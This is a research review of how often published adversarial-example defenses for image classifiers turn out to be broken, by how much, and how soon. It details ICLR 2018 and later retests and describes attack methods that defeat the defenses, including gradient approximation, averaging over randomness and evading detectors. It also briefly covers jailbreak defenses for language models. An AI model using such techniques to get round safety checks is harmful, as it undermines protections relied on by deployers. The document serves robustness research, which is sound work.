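# How often published adversarial defenses fail, by how much, and how soon

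## What a defense claims and when it counts as broken

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the most studied case, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and a classifier that had labelled the photograph a cat now labels it a dog. A defense is any method for preventing this. Some defenses change the model's training. Others try to detect and reject manipulated inputs, or to clean up inputs before the model classifies them.

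*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which describes a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, puts the number of papers on adversarial examples at more than 3,000. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, says that most papers proposing a defense quickly turn out to be incorrect. Putting numbers on "most" and "quickly" requires knowing what a defense claims and what would show the claim to be false.

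### The claim

Authors claim that a defense works under a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and how far the attacker may change the input. The attacker may want any wrong label, or one particular wrong label, which is harder to get. The limit on changes is usually a number called the perturbation budget, written ε. The most common measure of change is the max norm (written ℓ∞), under which no pixel value may change by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, which lets every value change by up to eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale used in image files. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it is 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is plainly visible but leaves the digit readable.

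A budget can be so large that no defense could meet it. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every MNIST image into the same solid grey, so no classifier can be right more than 10% of the time on the ten classes. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) made this point about a paper that reported over 60% accuracy at that budget and appeared at a leading computer security conference. The argument is enough to show that the reported accuracy was wrong, without running an attack.

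Suppose a classifier correctly labels 900 of 1,000 test images when nobody is attacking it. Its clean accuracy is 90%. An attacker then tries to alter each image within the budget, and the model still labels 500 correctly, so its robust accuracy is 50%. The 100 images it got wrong from the start count against both figures. The attack succeeded on 400 of the 900 images the model had originally labeled correctly, so its success rate is 44%. When a defense is tested with several attacks, an image should count as robust only if it survives all of them. For example, one attack might leave 560 images correct and another 540, while only 500 survive both.

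### Why the figure is an upper bound

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the fraction of test points that the classifier $f$ labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. For $n$ images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$ and a max-norm budget, that is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

Robust accuracy depends on every allowed perturbation, and nobody can try them all. Computing it exactly is intractable (NP-hard) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore run an attack, which is a search for a perturbation that works, and count the images on which the search fails. If the search finds an adversarial example, the defense has failed on that image. If it finds none, there may be none, or the search may have been poor.

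In the example, then, the evidence supports "at most 50%". If a better attack next year finds adversarial examples for 450 of the 500 surviving images, the figure drops to 5%. The model will not have changed, so the 50% was never true of it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explains that one successful attack refutes a claim, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Random testing doesn't help much, because an attacker searches for failures that random trials are likely to miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure.

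Certified defenses give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the model's answer on a given image. If the proofs cover 300 of the 1,000 images, true robust accuracy is between 30% and the 50% upper bound. The proofs hold only for the images checked, and the lower bound is often well below the model's robust accuracy.

### Attacks that know the defense

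In a white-box threat model, the attacker knows the model, its weights and the defense. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a system should stay secure even when everything about it is public except a small secret that the owner can easily replace. Random numbers that the defense draws afresh for each input qualify as such a secret, but the design of the defense doesn't.

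An attacker's knowledge of a defense matters only if the attacker uses it. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defense after that defense has been fully specified. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, explains the need for adaptive attacks with a cipher that shifts every letter thirteen places. Anyone can break it by shifting back thirteen. A new cipher that shifts by fourteen defeats that attack but is no safer. Similarly, an evaluation that uses only attacks from earlier papers may show only that the defense stops those attacks.

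Old attacks most often fail against new defenses because the defense leaves them without useful gradients. The standard white-box attack on an image classifier, projected gradient descent, works in small steps. It computes the gradient (how the model's error would change if each pixel value moved a little), moves the pixels in the direction that raises the error, pulls back any value that has left the budget, and repeats, often hundreds of times. If the defense rounds pixel values first, a tiny change to the input has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero. If it transforms the input at random, the gradient points in a different direction each time it is computed. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients obfuscated. The attack stalls and measured robust accuracy stays high, but adversarial examples still exist within the budget, and a different search can find them. To attack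 defenses that use rounding or similar steps, Athalye and colleagues run the defense unchanged and substitute a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that rescaling a classifier's scores can make it look more robust than it is. Multiplying the final scores by a large constant leaves the decision on every image unchanged, but the confidence in the top class rounds to 1 and the gradient of the usual error measure, which many attacks follow, rounds to zero. Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient vanished almost everywhere, divided its scores by a constant, and got a much more accurate estimate of its robustness from the same attack. Croce and colleagues exclude zero-gradient classifiers from their leaderboard, along with randomized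 classifiers and those that run an optimization loop on each input, because in defenses that lack a certificate, these features often hinder attacks without adding much robustness.

In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial examples against the model as they train it, and teach it to label them correctly. In 2020 Croce and Hein called it one of the few approaches that nobody had yet defeated. But it lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard at 8/255 has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, compared with 99.5% clean accuracy for the best ordinary model. CIFAR-10 has small images and only ten classes, and the attacker is tightly limited, yet *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes robustness in this "toy" setting as largely unsolved.

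### What to count as a break

A break is a public demonstration that a defense's robustness claim is false under its own threat model. The break is complete if the defended model is little or no more robust than an undefended one, and partial otherwise. Each part of this definition involves a choice, and people who count failures have made different choices.

The clause about the threat model is the least controversial. If authors claim robustness to one kind of change up to a certain size, an attacker who succeeds with another kind has learned something useful, but in the words of Carlini and colleagues this "is not a break of the defense". Judging defenses by their own claims makes modest claims hard to refute. A defense claimed to have 50% robust accuracy is broken if it delivers 40%, while one claimed to have 20% is unbroken if it delivers 20%, even though the first is more robust. Similarly,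 if authors claim robustness only against an attacker who has never heard of the defense, an adaptive attack does not strictly contradict them. A count of broken defenses must then exclude the defense or hold it to a standard its authors never accepted. Athalye and colleagues, who tested the white-box claims at one 2018 conference, excluded a paper that argued only black-box security, where the attacker cannot inspect the model.

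Whether a defense counts as broken also depends on how far its accuracy must fall. Suppose four defenses each have 90% clean accuracy and claim 50% robust accuracy, and retests find robust accuracies of 48%, 30%, 5% and 0%. If any shortfall from the claim is a failure, all four have failed. If robust accuracy must drop below half of clean accuracy, three have failed. Two have failed if it must be close to zero, and one if it must be exactly zero. The failure rate therefore ranges from 25% to 100%, depending on the threshold.

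Published counts use different criteria for a broken defense. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defense, on more than 50 models and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases. If any drop counts as a break, almost all of the models failed, but the drop exceeded 10% for only 13. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) retested thirteen defenses. Its stated goal was to show that the original evaluations were inadequate, not to reduce accuracy to 0%, though most of the defenses did fall to the level of a baseline model. Athalye and colleagues use the word "completely" for breaks that left some defenses with 5% or 9% accuracy.

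*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well language models can attack defenses, counts an attack as successful when robust accuracy is less than half of clean accuracy. This rule suits the benchmark's purpose, but it does not depend on the accuracy claimed for a defense. By Bunzel's figures, the leaderboard's models for CIFAR-100 (a harder dataset with 100 classes) average 66.61% clean and 32.12% robust accuracy. A model with those numbers would count as successfully attacked even if its paper had claimed only 32% robust accuracy. The benchmark's text warns against treating a success as a definitive break.

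At the standard budgets, an ordinary classifier usually keeps almost no accuracy under a competent attack, so its undefended level is close to zero. But authors often add a new component to a model that has already had adversarial training, and such a model may hold near 50% on its own. If the combination's claimed accuracy is 80% and a retest finds 50%, the new component has contributed nothing, but the definition above counts the break as only partial unless the comparison is with the model minus that component. That comparison seems better because it isolates the new component's effect.

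The failure rate also depends on what is counted. One paper may contain several defenses, and several groups may have implemented the same one. The collection behind the 2025 benchmark comprises 46 papers, 40 code repositories and 51 implementations, so the same set of failures gives three different rates. Croce and Hein's 50-odd models come from 35 papers. Revisions complicate the count further. When Carlini reduced the accuracy of the 2024 security-conference defense to 0% by changing one line of its evaluation code, the authors added a component that their paper had not described. He broke that with another one-line change, they revised the code again, and he broke it a third time. This could be one failure or three, and a count by version would measure the time to failure afresh from each revision. Counting by paper seems closest to what a reader wants to know, which is whether to believe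 a published claim, though a paper with one weak variant among several good ones then counts as a failure.

For language models, some of these choices have no settled answer. Attackers may usually write any text they like, so there is no perturbation budget. Whether an attack succeeded is also partly a matter of opinion, because a person or, more often, another language model has to judge whether the output was harmful. Rando and colleagues argue that this makes progress on defenses much harder to track than it was for image classifiers. Counts for language models therefore tend to use attack success rate, and rates from different studies may not be comparable.

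There are three quantities to estimate. The failure rate is the number of broken defenses divided by the number a study tested, and it applies only to the list the study drew them from, its sampling frame. The size of the fall is the claimed robust accuracy minus the robust accuracy in a retest with the strongest later attack that respects the defense's threat model, so a drop from 50% to 5% is 45 percentage points. The time to break is the time from a defense's first public appearance to its first public break. A defense that nobody has broken has only a minimum time to break, which grows each year. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Averaging over the broken defenses alone would make the typical lifetime look shorter than it is.

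## A full count for one conference: the ICLR 2018 defenses

The nearest thing to a complete count of failed defenses covers one leading machine-learning conference, the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Athalye and colleagues tested all nine accepted defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. They left out two certified defenses and ensemble adversarial training, whose paper claimed only black-box security. That makes 12 accepted papers, though Athalye and colleagues put the total at 13 in a talk on the study.

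Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, each under the threat model in its own paper. The remaining two, both forms of adversarial training, withstood the attacks. According to the talk, most of the nine papers devoted about half their length to evaluation. But the tests mostly used attacks that the defenses happened to disable.

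### Three ways to lose the gradient

Gradients are *shattered* when a step in the defense, such as rounding, leaves the gradient missing or wrong. Three of the papers fall under this heading. Buckman and colleagues use thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Guo and colleagues alter each image before classifying it, for example by compressing it or rebuilding it from patches of clean images. To tell adversarial images from normal ones, Ma and colleagues use local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a statistic that describes how far an input lies from its neighbours inside the network.

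Gradients are *stochastic* when the defense makes random choices as it classifies. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP), by Dhillon and colleagues, randomly switches off some of the network's internal units and is more likely to keep the most active ones. Xie and colleagues resize each image by a random amount and pad it with a random border.

Gradients *vanish or explode* when a defense repeatedly feeds a network's output back in as its next input, which works like an extremely deep network. PixelDefend (Song et al.) and Defense-GAN (Samangouei et al.) both do this. Each uses a learned model of normal images to move every input towards the nearest normal image before classifying it.

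The attackers mostly used the smooth approximation described earlier against PixelDefend and the defenses with shattered gradients. Against randomized defenses, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, and ten draws per step were enough for SAP.

### Claims and retests

The table gives the original claims and the retest results for all nine papers. A max-norm budget of 0.031 is the usual 8/255. Two papers instead limit the root-mean-square (RMS) change, which averages over the whole image, so a few pixels can change a lot.

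| Defense | Dataset | Budget | Claimed robust accuracy | Retested robust accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 50% alone; 80% with adversarial training | 0% alone; 30% with adversarial training | Complete break |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.05 RMS | Over 60% | 0% | Complete break |
| LID detector | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | No accuracy claim | 5% | Complete break |
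| SAP | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Not given in the retest | 0% (0.1% after a correction) | Complete break |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% | Complete break |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 46% | 9% | Complete break |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 RMS | About 70% to over 95%, depending on the model | 55% | Partial break |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Not given in the retest | 47% | Stood |
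| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 16% | 15% | Stood |

The claims were not all measured the same way. The 32.8% for random resizing covers only images that the classifier got right before the attack. The Defense-GAN range comes from an attack with no limit on the size of the change. The retest paper's summary table also differs from its text in places. The budget for input transformations is 0.005 in the table and 0.05 in the text, and the figure for cascade adversarial training is 15% in the table and 16% in the text.

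The researchers who proposed thermometer encoding, input transformations, random resizing and PixelDefend also suggested adding adversarial training, but Athalye and colleagues' summary table reports all four defenses without it. Their text gives combined results for thermometer encoding and PixelDefend, and PixelDefend with adversarial training was no more robust than adversarial training alone. The paper gives no combined result for the other two, which are ImageNet defenses. When asked in the talk whether they had tried such combinations, the attackers answered "not usually". The zeros for the two ImageNet defenses show that the transformations do not protect an ordinary classifier, but leave open what the full combination would have scored. The results for thermometer encoding and PixelDefend suggest that it would have gained little.

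Thermometer encoding is the clearest case of a defense that made adversarial training less robust. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman et al., 2018) reported raising the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%. Ordinary gradient descent cannot run on the encoded inputs, so Buckman et al. built their own attack and used it for both training and testing. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% figure with that attack, then cut accuracy to 30% with a stronger one. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding lowered accuracy by 17 points. They attributed the drop to the model having trained against a comparatively weak attack, which left it unable to withstand a stronger one.

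The original papers on PixelDefend and random resizing had each considered a stronger attack and dismissed it. Song and colleagues thought that attacking PixelDefend from end to end would be too difficult, because the gradients vanish and the attack takes a lot of computation. The attackers got around this by not computing the exact gradient, and accuracy fell from 46% to 9%. Xie and colleagues wrote that an attack covering more of their random choices would be "computationally impossible". Averaging over those choices reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though an image counted as broken only if the model got it wrong ten times out of ten.

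The attacks on the two ImageNet defenses were targeted, meaning they tried to force a specific wrong label. Some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are nearly alike, and mistaking one breed of dog for another is little evidence of poor robustness. The attackers picked a wrong class at random for each of 1,000 images and succeeded in forcing it every time against both defenses, so a lenient measure of success is unlikely to explain these results. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, they used the whole test set and accepted any wrong label.

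Calling the LID detector a broken defense is more debatable. Ma and colleagues told the attackers that they had not intended it as a defense, but they had argued that it was hard to evade, citing an adaptive attack of their own that never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and generated adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images. At half the usual budget, the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%. The retest refutes a claim about detection, but whether that counts as a failed defense depends on how strictly one reads the original paper.

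Defense-GAN is the one partial break, and it survived partly because of its own errors. The attackers found adversarial examples among the images that the defense's generator could produce, using changes only about one and a half times as large as those that fool an undefended classifier. If Defense-GAN always found the nearest image its generator could produce, it would leave those examples unchanged, and its accuracy would be 0%. But the real defense searches imperfectly, and its errors altered the examples enough that they stopped fooling the classifier. A second attack, aimed at the defense as implemented, succeeded 45% of the time. That leaves an accuracy of at most 55%, which depends on the flawed search and applies only to MNIST, the easiest dataset in the table. The Defense-GAN paper did not show that the defense works on CIFAR-10.

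### Signs in the original papers

Some of the original evaluations contained results that could not be right. White-box attacks should never perform worse than attacks made without full knowledge of the model, because a white-box attacker can use the same methods. Yet in the thermometer encoding paper, adversarial examples made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, since they can replace it with a picture of something else. But the unlimited attack in the Defense-GAN paper succeeded against the strongest model less than 5% of the time, and the one in the LID paper never succeeded. In each case, the search for adversarial examples had probably got stuck.

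The SAP paper tested its defense with a single step along the gradient. This attack is weak against any model and nearly useless against a randomized one, because the gradient comes from a single random draw.

Athalye and colleagues list these mismatches as symptoms of obfuscated gradients, along with random guessing that finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. They say the symptoms may not catch every case, but a reviewer of thermometer encoding could have made the comparison using only numbers already in the paper.

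### Why adversarial training stood

Madry and colleagues trained their network against projected gradient descent, the same kind of attack that the retest used. The network's gradients stayed informative, so the attacks worked properly. They left 47% of test images correctly classified, which did not contradict the paper's claim. Madry and colleagues had also run all the checks for obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommend in the retest. Athalye and colleagues note that other researchers had found adversarial training hard at the scale of ImageNet, and that training on max-norm changes gives only limited protection against other kinds of change.

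The second paper, by Na and colleagues, held up because it accurately reported a defense that is not very robust. Their cascade method generates adversarial examples on one trained model and uses them, along with quickly generated single-step examples, to train another. The resulting model keeps 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where the method of Madry and colleagues keeps over 70%. Na and colleagues had attacked their own model with a strong optimization method and published the low accuracy they found.

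### Replies and a correction

Athalye and colleagues said in their talk that they had shown their results to the defenses' authors and had first reproduced each original claim against the weaker attacks. They acknowledged on a slide that they might have got something wrong, and pointed to their public code. In their paper, they thank at least one author from each of five of the broken defenses for discussing the work. They also report one reservation from the researchers who proposed the input transformations, that their defense may be stronger if the attacker lacks complete information about how it rebuilds images from patches. That would be a narrower threat model than the one in the retest.

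One of the nine results rested on a mistake, which SAP's first author and one of the attackers explained two years later in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020). SAP classifies an image by averaging the outputs of many random passes through the network, but Carlini's re-implementation for the 2018 study left out the averaging. To match SAP's reported clean accuracy of about 83% without it, he had to double the number of units sampled in each layer. This kept more units active, so he attacked a weaker version of the defense.

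When Dhillon and Carlini ran the 2018 attack on a correct version of SAP, it failed on most images, and SAP kept its originally reported accuracy. Even after more than 10,000 steps, the attack produced the chosen wrong label less than half the time. Adversarial examples transferred from the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time, another sign that the defense was hiding the gradient. So they changed the attack to follow the undefended network's gradient while checking each attempt against the defended model, which reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1%.

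The verdict on SAP therefore survived, but the published evidence for it was invalid until 2020, and only six of the seven breaks had a sound public demonstration before then. A flawed re-implementation can make a defense look worse than it is. Dhillon and Carlini say that the error came to light only because both sides had released their code. When Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper, complete source code was available for four of the nine defenses, which did not include SAP or PixelDefend. They tested PixelDefend with a newer version of its image model because a trained copy was available. Nobody has reported that this affected the result, but such substitutions are a reason to trust a retest more when it runs the defense's original code.

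### What 7 of 9 measures

The same results support several failure rates, and they answer different questions.

| Ratio | Share | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 9 | 78% | How often did an uncertified white-box claim at this conference prove false? |
| 6 of 9 | 67% | How often did such a defense turn out to give little or no protection? |
| 7 of 12 | 58% | What share of all the accepted defense papers did the study break? |

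The third ratio counts the three papers not tested in this study as if they had passed, so it is a minimum for the conference. Carlini later summarized the study as showing that over half of the defense papers accepted at ICLR 2018 were incorrect. This is true whether the total was 12 or 13, since 7 of 13 is 54%, but only if Defense-GAN is counted. Complete breaks alone make up half of 12 papers or 46% of 13. Excluding the LID detector, on the ground that it was never a defense, lowers the first ratio only slightly, to 6 of 8, or 75%.

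For a reader who wants to know about this one conference, 7 of 9 has no sampling error, because the study tested every paper that met its rule. Uncertainty enters when the nine stand in for a wider group, such as similar defenses at other conferences. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express it. It collects all the true failure rates that are reasonably compatible with what the study observed. With an observed rate $\hat p$, a sample of $n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its limits are

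$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 7 of 9, $\hat p$ is 0.778 and the interval is $(0.991 \pm 0.345)/1.427$, or roughly 45% to 94%. If the true rate were 45%, seven or more failures in nine would occur about one time in twenty. For complete breaks only, the interval is 35% to 88%. The study therefore rules out the idea that such claims rarely fail, but it doesn't show whether half of them are false or nearly all.

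Even that range is probably too narrow. The formula assumes nine independent draws from the wider group, but these nine papers came from a single year, when many authors were making the same mistake. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, and one team attacked all seven with a small set of related techniques. The failure rate could be quite different at a conference where authors had learned to avoid obfuscated gradients.

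Of the nine defenses, the attacks broke all seven that relied on obfuscated gradients and neither of the two based on adversarial training. The Wilson intervals, 65% to 100% for the first group and 0% to 66% for the second, barely overlap. The difference is suggestive, but the second group had only two papers, and the attackers identified what the other seven had in common while breaking them.

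## Counts from selected groups of image defenses, 2017 to 2022

Four more studies each tested between nine and thirteen defenses. None covered a whole conference, so the results depend on how each team chose which defenses to attack. The teams also did not all define failure the same way.

### Ten detection methods, 2017

After early attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly failed, researchers turned to detecting and rejecting them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods from the first seven papers to propose detectors, three of which contained two methods each. Because they chose the papers by date, they could not pick weak targets.

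An attacker with full knowledge of the detector evaded all ten detectors. So did an attacker who knew the method but not the trained detector, by training a copy on other data and attacking that. Six of the ten did much worse than their authors believed even against an attacker who did not know a detector was there.

Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, the retrained classifier caught 98.5% of the examples that Carlini and Wagner made against the original one. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the retrained classifier, it succeeded every time, though it had to change the images about 10% more. Gong and colleagues trained a separate detector, which caught 98%. To get past it, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into one function with eleven outputs, in which the eleventh is the largest whenever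 the detector flags an image. An ordinary attack that targets one of the other ten outputs then has to fool both the classifier and the detector. This attack also succeeded every time, again with slightly larger changes.

Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest change of any size that evaded each detector, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and checked how much the detector increased that distance. Five detectors did not increase it, three increased it a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. An informed attacker can therefore evade all 10, but only 5 gave no protection at all. Some of the tests also went beyond the original claims. Neither Grosse's team nor Gong's had claimed that their detector worked on CIFAR-10, where catching 70% of attacks meant rejecting 40% of normal images.

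### Thirteen conference papers, 2020

Tramèr and colleagues asked whether better testing had led to defenses that worked. They considered only papers accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. They wanted each defense to illustrate a distinct idea, so when two shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one.

The thirteen overlap more than this rule suggests. Three are ensembles, which combine the answers of several models, and the attackers added one of these to see whether it would do better than another that had already failed. Two are detectors that rely on similar ideas. Other choices made the attackers' task harder. The attackers picked asymmetrical adversarial training because its authors "seemed to have done everything right", and at first expected it to withstand their attacks. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*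 (Carlini, 2020), a post about the study, describes the thirteen simply as defenses that looked interesting.

The thirteen defenses were not a random sample, and the attackers do not list the papers they passed over. But they published results for every defense they initially selected, and they circumvented all thirteen in two months of work. Twelve of the thirteen author teams confirmed that the attacks worked, and the other team did not reply.

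The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm budget of 8/255, unless otherwise noted. For three defenses, the retest paper does not give a single claimed figure.

| Defense | Method | Claimed | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | 13.1%; 50.0% with adversarial training | 0%; 0.16% with adversarial training |
| The Odds are Odd | Rejects inputs whose class scores react unusually to noise | Detects 71.4% of attacks | Detects none |
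| Generative classifier | Asks how well each label explains the image | Not given | 0% |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Compresses the image before classifying it | Over 75% with 55 MNIST pixels changed | Half the images fall to about 15 changed pixels |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Changes the training objective | 24% under a standard attack | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Ensemble of models trained on different tasks | 57% | Under 5% |
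| Ensemble diversity | Ensemble trained to disagree on wrong labels | 48.4% at budget 0.01 | 0% at budget 0.01 |
| EMPIR | Ensemble of models with different numerical precision | 13.5% at budget 0.1 | 1.5% at budget 0.031 |
| Temporal dependency | Detects altered speech recordings | Not given | Detects none |
| Mixup inference | Blends the input with other images | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image | 35%; 50% with adversarial training | 15%; 32% with adversarial training |
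| Asymmetrical adversarial training | One adversarially trained detector per class | 30% or 55%, depending on the version | 11% or 37% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | Rejects inputs that are too sensitive to noise or too hard to attack | Not given | 0%, with no attacks detected |

Eleven of these breaks are complete when each defense is compared with the same model without the new component. Mixup inference is one of the eleven even though it kept 43.9% accuracy under attack, because the adversarially trained model it was added to has 42.5% without it. The speech detector raised the typical change an attacker needed from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536, which is almost no protection. The two partial breaks are ME-Net and asymmetrical adversarial training. Each kept some robustness that an ordinary model lacks, but less than standard adversarial training provides.

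Two of the defenses made adversarial training worse, as thermometer encoding had in 2018. ME-Net with adversarial training kept 32% accuracy under attack, compared with over 40% for the same network with adversarial training alone, probably because the attack used in training was again too weak. The accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All under attack fell from a claimed 50% to almost zero.

The attackers reasonably caution that some version of these techniques may still improve robustness, but that possibility does not make any of the thirteen claims correct.

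### Why the authors' own attacks failed

Ten of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack. The exceptions were the papers on the sparse Fourier transform, the Max-Mahalanobis loss and EMPIR. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the tools for a proper test already existed, but authors mostly used them badly, often by reusing an attack that had worked on an earlier defense.

Most of the errors were ordinary, such as running an attack for too few steps. The original evaluation of ensemble diversity used only ten steps for its main attacks. Tramèr and colleagues started from that evaluation's code and tripled the step size, which cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and trying three times per image cut it to 7%. They then used a different kind of attack, which starts from a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong and moves back towards the original.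 This cut accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times cut accuracy to 0%.

The mixup inference paper tried to account for the defense's randomness by attacking each image several times and averaging the resulting perturbations. But averaging several failed attacks rarely gives a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked the whole procedure, including the blending, and averaged the gradient over many blends at each step.

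The mistake was harder to spot with asymmetrical adversarial training. In one version of this defense, a classifier picks a label and the detector for that label decides whether to accept the image. The defense paper's attack first fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the confidence of every wrong-label detector. Only the detector for the chosen label matters, so the attack used some of its limited budget on detectors it didn't need to fool. Tramèr and colleagues targeted each of the nine wrong labels separately and kept the best result, which reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

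The Odds are Odd detects the images that standard attacks produce, which either lie very close to the boundary between two labels or get an abnormally confident wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues broke it with an attack designed around what the detector measures. They altered the input until its scores for all ten labels matched those of an ordinary image from another class. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught between 10% and 17% of the attempts. When they also accounted for the detector's random noise, it caught none.

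Carlini thinks these failures were basically the same as earlier ones. He writes that in all cases the papers' results come from disabling the attack's optimization, despite their lengthy arguments to the contrary. The case studies are more mixed. Tramèr and colleagues saw no sign of obfuscated gradients in asymmetrical adversarial training, where the original attack pursued the wrong objective. A defense can therefore pass checks for the symptoms from 2018 and still have a badly overstated accuracy.

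### Better testing, same result

Testing clearly improved between 2017 and 2020. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defenses came with an adaptive evaluation in 2017, but one third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Source code was available, publicly or on request, for all thirteen defenses in the 2020 group, whereas complete code existed for only four of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses. Yet later attacks broke all ten detection methods, seven of the nine ICLR defenses and all thirteen defenses in the 2020 group.

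The trend is rough because its figures come from different kinds of paper, chosen in different ways. The 2017 and 2018 figures come from the early detectors and the ICLR papers, and the last figure matches the 2020 group of thirteen defenses, of which ten (77%) had an adaptive attack. Since all thirteen failed, the study cannot show whether adaptive testing improves a defense's chances. An adaptive attack in a paper is not enough to make its result trustworthy, because all ten papers that had one overstated their defense's robustness.

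Carlini suggests a reason. Someone who has spent six months on a defense gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences rarely accept negative results.

### Nine defenses under black-box attack, 2020 to 2021

Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021), in *Beware the Black-Box*, measured how much protection nine defenses give when the attacker cannot see inside the model. Each defense combined different methods, and most came from leading machine-learning or computer-vision conferences. The strongest attacker in the study has the defense's training images and collects the defense's answers on them. This attacker then trains a substitute model to imitate those answers, runs white-box attacks on the substitute and sends the resulting images to the defense.

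Seven of the nine improved on an undefended network by less than 25 percentage points. Mahmood and colleagues calculate the improvement by taking the share of adversarial examples that the defended network labels correctly and subtracting the share that an undefended network labels correctly under the same kind of attack. The calculation leaves out the robustness originally claimed for the defense, so it cannot show that a defense is broken, and Mahmood and colleagues state that they do not aim to claim that any is. Seven of nine is 78%, the same as the failure rate for ICLR 2018, but here it is not a failure rate.

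If an undefended network labels 40% of the adversarial examples correctly and a defended one labels 60%, the gain is 20 points and the defense counts as marginal, even if the claimed accuracy was only 50%. If the figures are 10% and 40%, the gain is 30 points and the defense passes, even if the claimed accuracy was 70%.

Mahmood and colleagues also departed from the original tests by leaving out adversarial training, to isolate what each defense adds, and by running some defenses on datasets they weren't designed for. One of these defenses, a barrage of random image transformations, had previously been tested only on ImageNet. They also excluded attacks that rely on queries alone, because a little randomness in the defense can defeat them. The study is useful for comparing defenses against a weaker attacker, but it doesn't add to a count of breaks.

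### Nine test-time defenses, 2022

After training, some defenses still do extra work on each new input, either to clean it or to adjust the model, usually through a series of small optimization steps. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine of these in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* and describe them as a representative variety of the latest ones. They did not require conference acceptance, and the nine included two preprints and a workshop paper.

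For each defense they also measured the static model, meaning the fixed classifier underneath. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except for Chen et al., who claimed robustness at the smaller budget of 2/255.

| Defense | Claimed | Retested | Static model alone | Computing time, compared with the static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang et al. | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Chen et al. | 50% (34.5% when reproduced) | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59 times |
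| Wu et al. | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Alfarra et al. | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Shi et al. | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
| Qian et al. | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4 times |
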